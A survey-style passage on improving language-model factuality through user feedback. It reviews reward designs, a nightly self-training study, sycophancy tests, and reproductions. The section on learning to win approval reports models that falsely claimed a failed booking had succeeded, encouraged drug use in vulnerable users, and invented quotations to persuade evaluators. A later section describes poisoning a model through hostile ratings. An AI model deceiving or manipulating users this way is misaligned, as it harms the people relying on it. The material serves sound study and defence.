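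Other rewards give less credit for declining than for a correct answer. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues examined, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that has probability *p* of being right earns an average of 3*p* − 1 points by answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above 2/3. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating such a threshold in the question, whereas KnowRL's reward fixes it. *BARREL* (2025) ranks the three outcomes in the same order as KnowRL.

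Training can also reward a model for accurately stating its confidence in each claim. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that training for accuracy and confidence together gave a weak signal about confidence. The model reported confidence near 1 for most claims, so its confidence score mostly rose and fell with its accuracy.

### Specifying what an answer should cover

A count of supported claims doesn't show whether an answer includes what the user needs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave each question a checklist of required and optional points, which language models had written. Their best-balanced reward was

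reward = 0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*R*

where *G* is 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise. *C* is the checklist score, with up to 0.8 for required points and the remaining 0.2 for optional points once the answer covers all the required ones. *R* again records whether a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist score | Factual sentences per answer |
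|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Support and checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

Rewarding only support nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but answers covered less of what the question asked for. In early runs with a second model, answers got shorter so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The combined reward improved both support and coverage, but it raised the share of fully supported answers by only about 6 points, compared with 20 when only support was rewarded.

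That improvement didn't extend to biographies written from memory. About 10% of Qwen3-4B's biographies were fully supported before training and fewer than 1% after it, whichever reward Wang and colleagues used. They attribute the near-zero scores to gaps in the model's knowledge, which this training wasn't designed to fill.

In a related approach, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model both for recalling verified facts already in the original model's knowledge and for avoiding false claims.

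### Do the gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five factuality-training methods, including FLAME, KnowRL and the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They did not fully reproduce any of the published results.

The researchers reproduced FLAME's gain in factual precision. The retrained model scored 54.2% on biographies, higher than the published 47.9%. But its answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with those of a model trained in the ordinary way, below the published 51.2%. The researchers had to replace parts of FLAME that its developers hadn't released, which may explain some of the difference.

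FactAlign, which uses KTO, labels an answer good if its SAFE score is above the model's own average. It also trains on labels for individual sentences. The model that the developers released gained about 2.7 points over its starting point, but one that Amatya and colleagues trained lost 2.6 points. They left out part of the original training data, so the gain may depend on that data more than on the method.

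They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and tested all five versions on the same questions. None of the methods substantially improved on the untrained model. FAITH, a method designed around short questions, had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% compared with 35.1%. But its biographies contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12.0 for the untrained model.

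Off-topic claims were also common, appearing in about two fifths of the long answers from every method that gave them. Excluding these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions.

When Amatya and colleagues tested the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, it raised biography precision from 35.8% to 36.9%. This is weaker evidence against the method, because the new run used a tenth of the original training and changed only a small set of added weights. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once. Their results show that large gains are hard to reproduce with limited training, and a full-scale attempt might do better.

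The checker is another source of uncertainty. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it would therefore penalize a model for many supported claims. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points, a bigger change than any training method produced.

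### Training every night on the day's work

Checker scores require evidence, but a model on somebody's phone may have only the user's reaction and its own judgement of its work. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a small model learns from these two signals every night. The paper is a single-author preprint that uses simulated users and measures task success, not factual accuracy.

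The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a judge decided which attempts the model should learn from. Each night, a program trained a small set of added weights on the accepted attempts and on recent examples from earlier days. It used supervised fine-tuning, plus DPO when a retry succeeded after a failed attempt. Kongsilp did 127 runs of this cycle, each lasting up to a year, with different judges and users.

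Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The score is the average reward, out of 100, on 50 tasks not used in training, and it started at about 13. The table shows the average on day 14 in the first experiment.

| Who decides which attempts succeeded | Score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| The benchmark, from the true outcome | 63.2 |
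| A fixed rule, from the kind of reaction the user gave | 41.6 |
| The model, from its own steps | 27.0 |
| The model, from its own steps and the user's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

The runs in which the model judged itself from its own steps had averaged 55 on day 7, so they lost about half of that score in a week. More time didn't help in five year-long runs where the model judged itself with the user's words available. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A run judged by the true outcome ended at 61. Changing the design of the added weights didn't stop the decline either.

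### When thanks count as success

Kongsilp next trained a separate model to read users' reactions and kept it frozen, so that the learning model couldn't change its own judge. The first version worked fairly well with users who reacted plainly. In the second version, users were more realistic and often polite about failures, and 3 of the 5 runs collapsed to scores of 0 to 3 after one night.

Each of those three runs had learned from one to three failed attempts that ended politely. In one attempt, the model bought nothing, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The reader gave this message its top score.

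The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misread 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. By then, Kongsilp had seen the earlier failure and put an almost identical message in the guide for labelling the training data, so this wasn't an independent test.

With the third version, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, and the fifth collapsed after learning from a single attempt in which the model politely gave up. By day 60, the four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at most 10% of the attempts they learned from were failures. They learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when attempts were judged by their true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know why the scores fell, and suggests limiting true-outcome training to two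 attempts a day to test whether having so few attempts is the cause.

Another experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test with simulated customers. The agent changes bookings and orders in a database that the customer can't see, so the customer may thank it for work it didn't do. 80% of the attempts the model learned from were failures that the customer had thanked it for. The reader had understood the customers correctly, but the customers didn't know whether the attempts had succeeded.

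In conversations recorded before any training, the reader accepted 50% of successful retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. It accepted 6% of successful airline tasks and 30% of failed ones, so thanks in an airline conversation were evidence that the task had failed.

Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. When the true outcome determined what the model learned from, the rate still fell, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of the correct lessons in that case came from airline tasks, and the model got worse at the other two kinds of task. With three runs per judge, the gap between 4% and 13% could be chance.

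Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, those with a higher share of failures among the accepted attempts tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. Kongsilp calls the correlation partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed can only produce failures to learn from. Differences between judges also explain much of the correlation, which weakens to −0.61 when runs judged by the true outcome are excluded.

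The first night gives better evidence, because all the runs started from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, seven learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and that run had never learned from anything.

These results may not carry over to factual accuracy. Nearly all the improvement on WebShop came from learning to complete a purchase. Before training, the model bought something in 19% of tasks. After two weeks with the true outcome as judge, it bought something in 99%, but the products didn't match the requests any better. A few bad examples can teach a model to stop buying, but they might have less effect on its knowledge of dates. The true-outcome runs used no retries or DPO, which may explain part of their advantage.

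### Learning to win approval

In Kongsilp's customer-service test, the customers were sincere in their thanks but misinformed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn to mislead users to win approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds of KTO, using a language model to simulate users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

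In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. From this feedback, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to discourage the user from making the trip, or to act as though it hadn't tried to book. The false claim is a factual error that positive feedback made more likely.

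The researchers also tested whether feedback from a few users could make the model harmful. In a therapy-like setting, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Their background information suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were of this type, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behaviour. It gave the other users appropriate advice, so a test on average users would probably miss the problem.

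Standard tests often showed no increase in sycophancy or toxicity. Mixing safety examples into training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using an LLM judge to remove problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led the model to learn subtler manipulation.

The backgrounds contained deliberate clues about who was vulnerable, and real users may be harder to tell apart. The booking result doesn't depend on such clues, only on the user not seeing the error. Kongsilp's later experiment shows that hidden outcomes can also harm training when the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Both risks matter in practice because companies also train on signals from live users.

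### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Suppose a developer avoids all these problems and has a set of verified corrections. Training on them can still make the model less accurate on other questions, as Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and short factual questions such as who founded an organization. To find out whether the model knew a fact, they asked for it with 10 different sets of worked examples and collected 17 answers with each set. They labelled the fact unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then trained the model on training sets of the same size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts.

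The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. Let *k* be the number of known facts the model has learned, as a share of the whole training set, and *u* the same share for unknown facts. This formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*

For a training set of half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6% once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. This falls to about 36.4% once the model has learned the unknown facts too.

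The damage was greatest when every training fact was unknown. On questions about facts the original model knew best, accuracy was 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of the harm. Neither helps a developer who wants to teach the model a correction. The model probably won't have learned the new date for the bridge if training stops early, but longer training may make its other answers worse.

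Researchers have since looked for the cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which compares different types of knowledge and task, reports that after a model learns a new fact, it becomes more likely to give that answer even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model trained on the correct date for the Sydney Harbour Bridge might start giving 1932 for other bridges.

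FLAME avoids most of this problem by training the model on its own answers, but that can't teach the model a date it never knew. Users' corrections will often concern such facts, which is another reason to store the corrections outside the model. Training is better suited to more general behaviour, such as declining to answer when unsure.

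## Tests of mistaken and hostile feedback

Most of the experiments above gave the model accurate feedback, which models sometimes fail to use. Real users also approve wrong answers and object to correct ones, and a few may try to plant falsehoods.

### Errors that people miss

Confident wording makes factual errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using hidden instructions to make some answers cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked the answers that contained factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves.

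| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error | Most that the crowdworkers could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column divides the crowdworkers' rate by the researchers' rate. The result is an upper limit because some of the crowdworkers' marks were probably mistaken. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the figures are rough. Still, the crowdworkers' marks made the assertive answers look like the most accurate of the three styles, when they were the least accurate.

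Another group of crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the score the most, while a factual error had a much smaller effect. Scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer.

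| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of the model's answers that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but their accuracy hardly improved. In the reading task, the trained model often supported wrong answers with invented quotations or statistics that the evaluators found convincing.

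However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training probably caused much of this effect. The reward model for the reading task never received the passage, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The language model received just the first 482 tokens of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of these shortened passages left out information needed to answer the question. The training could therefore teach the model to be persuasive but had little chance of teaching it to answer correctly.

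Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used full passages and a newer language model and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with people.

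The original study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. It is better evidence about the evaluators, who accepted over 40% of the wrong answers in the reading task even before the training. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on users' own reactions has caused such problems in real products. (OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic after an update in 2025.)

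One remedy, which neither study tested, is to ask evaluators to quote the sentence that settles the question. They could still pick the wrong one, but a developer could see what they relied on.

### Objections to correct answers

Suppose the assistant correctly answers that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and the user replies, "No, it was 1923." To measure how often a model gives way, researchers ask questions with known answers, send an objection to each correct reply, and ask again. They then count how many correct answers the model abandons. A careful test also asks again without an objection, because some answers change anyway:

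effect of objection = share abandoned after an objection − share abandoned without one

*Are You Sure?* (2023) introduced an early test of this kind, the FlipFlop experiment. After an objection, all the models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their correct ones, yet accuracy still fell. This can happen when most first answers are correct, because the models can then still change more correct answers than wrong ones. The most harmful wording of the objection lowered accuracy almost three times as much as the least harmful.

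In the same year, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several production assistants. They also found that people and reward models often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. Many researchers have since blamed preference training for sycophancy.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. In one test, the models answered maths and medical questions and then faced increasingly forceful objections, ending with a citation. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer.

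| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

In this test, preference training made the problem worse only for OLMo. Across this test and two others, which measured agreement with opinions and flattery, it raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The pretrained models' high rates are harder to interpret, because these models may often change their answers even when no one objects. The results also don't rule out user feedback as a cause of the problem in commercial products, whose developers may train on very different data.

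Recent studies report widely varying rates at which models change their answers when users challenge them. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" made models change 4% to 11% of their answers. When the user asserted something false, the models replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 13% to 27.5% of trials. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did so in 18%.

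Small open models differ even more. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested them with objections that gave no reason or alternative answer. On multiple-choice questions that passed a screening, the objections reversed 0.8% of answers from Gemma-2-9B, 10.7% from Mistral-7B and 38.6% from Llama-3.1-8B.

Which models yield most to objections can depend on how the user objects. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Huang and Zhang replayed conversations with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with and without one line of objection. When judging whether an action was wrong, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 points more often if the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and 4.7 points more often if the user only mildly disputed the verdict. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 points for the confident opinion and 21.7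 points for the mild dispute. Across ten of the models, rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated.

These were moral judgements, so the changes weren't factual errors. But they show why a rate measured with one wording is weak evidence of how a model will respond to real users. Objections also had effects about 40 points larger on questions the model answered inconsistently than on those it always answered the same way.

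### When a model should change its answer

A low reversal rate isn't necessarily good, because a model that never changes its answer also ignores every valid correction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found the reverse problem in one Qwen and one Llama model. Objections made them abandon 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers. The same kinds of objection led them to correct only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones, partly because each question has only one right answer, so a model can replace one wrong answer with another.

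At these rates, even fairly good user feedback would lower accuracy. In the earlier example, 51% of the answers users flagged were wrong. If the Qwen model reconsidered all the flagged answers, its accuracy on them would fall from 49% to about 35%. It is therefore better to treat an objection such as "That's wrong" as a reason to check the answer than as a reason to change it.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) measures both failures. For questions that the model first answers correctly, the user objects without giving new information, and the test counts how many answers the model abandons. For questions that it first answers wrongly, the user supplies relevant evidence, and the test counts how many answers it corrects. One way to combine the two is

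score = (share of correct answers kept + share of wrong answers corrected) / 2

which works like balanced accuracy for a checker. The table applies it to four invented models that each start with 80 correct answers out of 100.

| Model | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Reversal rate | Final accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 80% | 50% |
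| Always changes | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 20% | 50% |
| Usually gives way wrongly | 14 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 16% | 68% | 46% |
| Usually corrects itself | 2 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 16% | 92% | 84% |

The last two models have the same reversal rate, but one becomes less accurate and the other more accurate. The combined score separates them, and it gives no advantage to a model that always or never changes its answer.

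A model could still do well by accepting a correction whenever the user cites something, so the test should also include false or irrelevant evidence against correct answers. A product faces the same problem if it asks users for evidence with their corrections. A user can cite a page that doesn't support the claim or doesn't exist, so the checker still has to open the source and test whether it entails the correction.

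Huang and Zhang's arithmetic questions show how much checking can help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of replies when the user didn't object and in 70% to 91% under most types of polite objection, and these recalculated answers were usually correct. When the user gave a contrary opinion fairly confidently, it abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than correct ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and abandoned correct answers 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Both models ran without extended reasoning, and using it might have changed the results.

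Putting a full calculation in Sonnet's first answer also made it less likely to give up a correct result. But a calculation containing an error could also make Sonnet less likely to give up a wrong one, which means that long explanations can make a model harder to correct.

Researchers disagree about whether resisting bad corrections has to make a model less open to good ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) showed 23 models answers from peers and found a trade-off between resisting wrong answers and accepting correct ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) attributes part of the apparent trade-off to tests that cut off the model's reasoning. When models had enough room to reason, self-correction became the larger effect in most of the paper's settings, though it tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

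Both results make sense if the remedies work differently. An instruction to stand firm mostly affects how readily a model changes its answer, while recalculating or looking up evidence can help it tell a good objection from a bad one.

Simple instructions have had mixed results. In *Room to Reconsider*, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason made no measurable difference. When its replies were short, it gave way 7.9% of the time without the instruction and 7.3% with it. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations. An instruction to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight but made seven colder towards users. Neither result measures factual accuracy.

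### False statements in a user's question

A user's mistake can also appear in the question itself. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested how seven models respond when a user mentions something false while asking for something else. In one version, a student preparing for an exam repeats a false statement and asks for search terms to learn more about it. In another, a professor asks for academic papers. The statements came from an exam benchmark in five languages.

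The models questioned the false statement in 65.3% of these replies. They questioned it more often when a user asked directly whether it was true, so they often failed to mention errors they could recognize. They also challenged a statement less often if the user attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend.

Even when a model objected, it was often vague. Models typically told the user plainly that they were wrong in fewer than half of their objections. In the others, they called the claim an oversimplification or gave a better version without saying the original was false. In 29.4% of all replies, the model both objected to the statement and praised or confirmed it, usually starting with the praise.

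The researchers showed some of these replies to 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each participant read five replies of one kind and rated the accuracy of the false statement before and after each reply. The replies refuted the statement directly, objected indirectly, affirmed it and then objected indirectly, or only affirmed it.

Among English and German speakers, only direct refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, most ratings were too high. The table shows how often participants rated the false statement as somewhat or very inaccurate after reading the reply.

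| Type of reply | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objection | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Direct refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

The Chinese speakers' ratings fell significantly only after replies that affirmed the statement and then objected indirectly. This unexpected result makes it risky to recommend one style for everyone. The Chinese speakers also had more formal education than the others, so language may not explain the difference.

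Participants may have missed the objection. The models' replies to these requests averaged 46.7 lines, and the objection usually appeared in only two or three of them. Reversal tests usually count a reply as a success if the model holds its position, but the user may not notice that it did. A user who still believes the false statement may later report a correct answer as an error.

The researchers also tried starting each reply with "Wait a minute" and letting the model continue. The models objected to more of the false statements, and some matched their performance when asked directly whether a statement was true. But some also objected to more true statements. The researchers didn't test these replies on people, so it is unknown whether the replies would correct more beliefs. Shorter replies with a clearer correction near the top also seem worth testing.

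### A hostile user's ratings

Some users may try to change what a model tells everybody else. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the model's answers. They mixed these ratings with ordinary feedback, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mixture using KTO, and then asked it questions without the attacker's prompts.

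Unless otherwise noted, the attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples. The table shows how often the trained model gave the false or harmful answer.

| Target | Choosing between two answers | Writing an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal or object | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | Little effect at ordinary volumes |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | Little effect at ordinary volumes |
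| Insecure computer code | 53% | 60% |

Guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so the 51% for invented things suggests that the model lost its preference for the true answer without gaining much preference for the false one. The result for financial news is stronger, though the model already chose the false headline about a third of the time before the attack.

When the model had to write its own answer about an invented thing or the news, it mostly reverted to its earlier answers. In a preliminary test with 10,000 training examples, half of them from the attacker, it produced the false content in 16% of answers. Few products would let one user supply half of their feedback. Insecure code is the more realistic danger, probably because the model could already write it and the feedback only had to change its preference.

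Even with only 100 hostile examples among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. But a large company may collect far more feedback, and the experiment doesn't show whether the pattern holds at that scale.

The attack was much weaker with DPO. Models trained this way chose the false option about 11% of the time and wrote false answers 5% of the time. The researchers call these effects comparable to those of KTO, which seems to understate the difference. They also tested only small open models, without the safeguards that commercial developers may use.

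The model's score on a short version of MMLU hardly changed after the attack, so a developer who retested only general ability would miss it. The tests also need questions about what the new feedback would teach the model, especially claims that recur in many ratings from one account.

### Filtering reports before using them

Hillel and colleagues call for better auditing and cleaning of feedback and for more robust training methods, but their main experiments don't test any defence. A developer could start by limiting how many ratings from each account enter training. If an attack's success depends on the number of hostile examples, a limit of five would force an attacker to use 20 accounts to supply 100. The limit would have little effect on honest users, but its effectiveness depends on how easily one person can open many accounts.

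A checker can also examine an approved answer before the model trains on it. The result depends partly on how the checker treats claims with no evidence for or against them. Some rewards, including the all-or-nothing reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues tested, penalize only claims that the evidence contradicts. An invented animal could pass that check because no document mentions it. Rejecting all unsupported claims would stop it, but would also discard true corrections that the search failed to confirm. Insecure code needs a different check, because code can be dangerous without containing a false statement.

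Developers could also give more weight to users whose earlier reports were accurate. In the earlier formula, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by *d*/*f*. That factor is 40 for someone who flags 40% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, but only 1 for someone who flags 5% of both.

The developer can estimate these rates only on answers that somebody has verified, and most users will have too few reports for a good estimate. Knowledge varies by subject, so a user's good record on medicine is weak evidence that their reports about bridges are correct. An attacker could build a good record before submitting false reports, which is a reason to cap the weight of any one account. Claimed authority is an even weaker basis for trusting a report, because anyone can say that a fact came from a textbook.

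Requiring several users to agree protects against isolated mistakes. Suppose 20 people independently see the same answer and, as before, 5% of answers are wrong, and each person flags 10% of wrong answers and 0.5% of correct ones.

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag | 33% | 88% |
| At least two flags | 88% | 61% |

The second rule makes the flags much more reliable but misses more errors. It is also useless for a question that only one person asks. Even for common questions, a model may word its answer differently each time, so the developer has to work out which reports are about the same claim.

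People can also disagree about real errors. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, annotators had passed a qualification test and could compare each summary with its source. Their agreement on whether a summary contained any factual error was only 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For errors that distorted the source, it was 0.19. A strict agreement rule would discard many correct reports of that kind, so a lone report with good evidence should still go to a checker or a person.

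Agreement among users doesn't protect against wrong feedback if they share a misconception or one person controls several accounts. Agreement can also mislead a model that sees the reports directly. In the tests on 23 models, one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of a model's correct answers on MMLU, and four wrong peers who agreed reversed 22.8%. Adding a correct answer to an otherwise wrong group reduced the reversals by 7.5 percentage points. The developer should count agreement outside the model and, if the model sees users' reports, include those that disagree.

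## Evidence from deployed systems

A filter is useful only if users send enough reports to filter. Logs of real conversations give some idea of how many they send, and a few companies have published results from testing or training models on their users' reactions. Most of this evidence concerns what users liked, and only a small part measures factual accuracy.

### How often users give feedback in a chat

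Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2024) took the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models. After they removed the offensive and non-English ones, 223 remained, of which 77 (35%) contained feedback.

Most of that feedback was of little use for finding factual errors. Of the 101 messages or parts of messages that counted as feedback, 37 repeated or rephrased a request, 24 asked for clarification and 9 were positive. The other 31 told the model it was wrong, and 18 of those included a correction. A correction may concern what the user wanted ("No, I wanted...") rather than a fact, so factual corrections appeared in at most about 8% of the conversations.

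The share is lower still across all chats, because in about two thirds of the full collection the user never replied to the model's first answer and so couldn't give this kind of feedback. The researchers' automatic method marked feedback in 115,312 of the remaining conversations, or about 12% of the full million. That count is rough because the method has low precision and recall.

Users often say nothing when the model makes a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a 2019 dataset of chatbot conversations, in which annotators marked 48 errors in a sample of 100. Users gave feedback only 11 times. If each of those reactions concerned a different error, 37 errors (77%) drew no complaint. The rate of feedback is higher in newer data, which the researchers suggest may be because people now expect more of chatbots.

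Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, a collection from users who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their chats. In longer conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. This isn't a fair estimate for chats in general, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in these LMSYS conversations. The definition of feedback is also broad enough to include requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", although the plot may contain no error.

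A developer with millions of conversations has to find user feedback automatically, which is harder in a full conversation than in a short extract. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations, and 61% of what it flagged was actually feedback.

The meaning of praise also depends on the product. In WildChat, the prompts that drew praise were the best written on average, which may mean users were thanking the model for good answers to demanding requests. In LMSYS, they were the worst written, and many came from people trying to get the model to break its rules.

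### Training on feedback from logs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on about 8,400 examples that had drawn positive feedback. GPT-4 rated the fine-tuned model's answers above the original's in 78% of comparisons, but training on the same number of randomly chosen chats achieved 75%. Nearly all of the gain came from training on chats of any kind, since the original model had only been pretrained. Adding complaints as negative examples, using KTO, raised the rate from 78% to 79%.

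Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a user's complaint helps when training a model. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write new answers to 20,000 prompts. In one version it was given the prompt and the user's complaint about the old answer, and in the others only the prompt. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the new answers. GPT-4 scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex requests from WildBench. The table shows the results with WildChat data.

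| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Old answers, labelled as liked or disliked (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

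Using the complaints gave the best scores on the short questions but much worse scores on the complex ones, where Vicuna scored lower than it had at the start. Liu and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that WildBench requests are already clear and detailed, so a model that has learned to guess what users leave unsaid may follow them less closely.

The prompts that drew complaints were also not especially useful for training. Both models did slightly better on WildBench after training on random prompts instead.

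GPT-4 assigned these scores for general quality, so a model that corrected a date without improving its style would gain little. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have since argued that such judges understate the value of feedback. The experiment is good evidence that complaints from logs don't reliably improve a model's answers overall, but weak evidence about whether they could reduce factual errors, because nobody counted the errors.

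### Flagged errors as a test set

OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations that users flagged as containing factual errors, removes identifying details, and counts the errors new models make when tested on them. Three of its launch announcements, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *GPT‑5.5 Instant*, give results from such tests. Two of them also give results for a separate set of prompts about high-stakes subjects such as medicine, law and finance.

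| Model | Compared with | Conversations that users flagged | High-stakes prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web access | Earlier models | Hallucination rate 22.5% lower | 26.8% lower |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web access | Earlier models | Hallucination rate 9.6% lower | 19.7% lower |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | Claims 33% less likely to be false, answers 18% less likely to contain an error | – |
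| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |

All of these changes are relative. A fall of 22.5% could mean a drop from 40% to 31% or from 4% to 3.1%, which would matter very differently to a user. The rows also use different measures and comparison models, so multiplying the changes together wouldn't give the total improvement since GPT-5.2.

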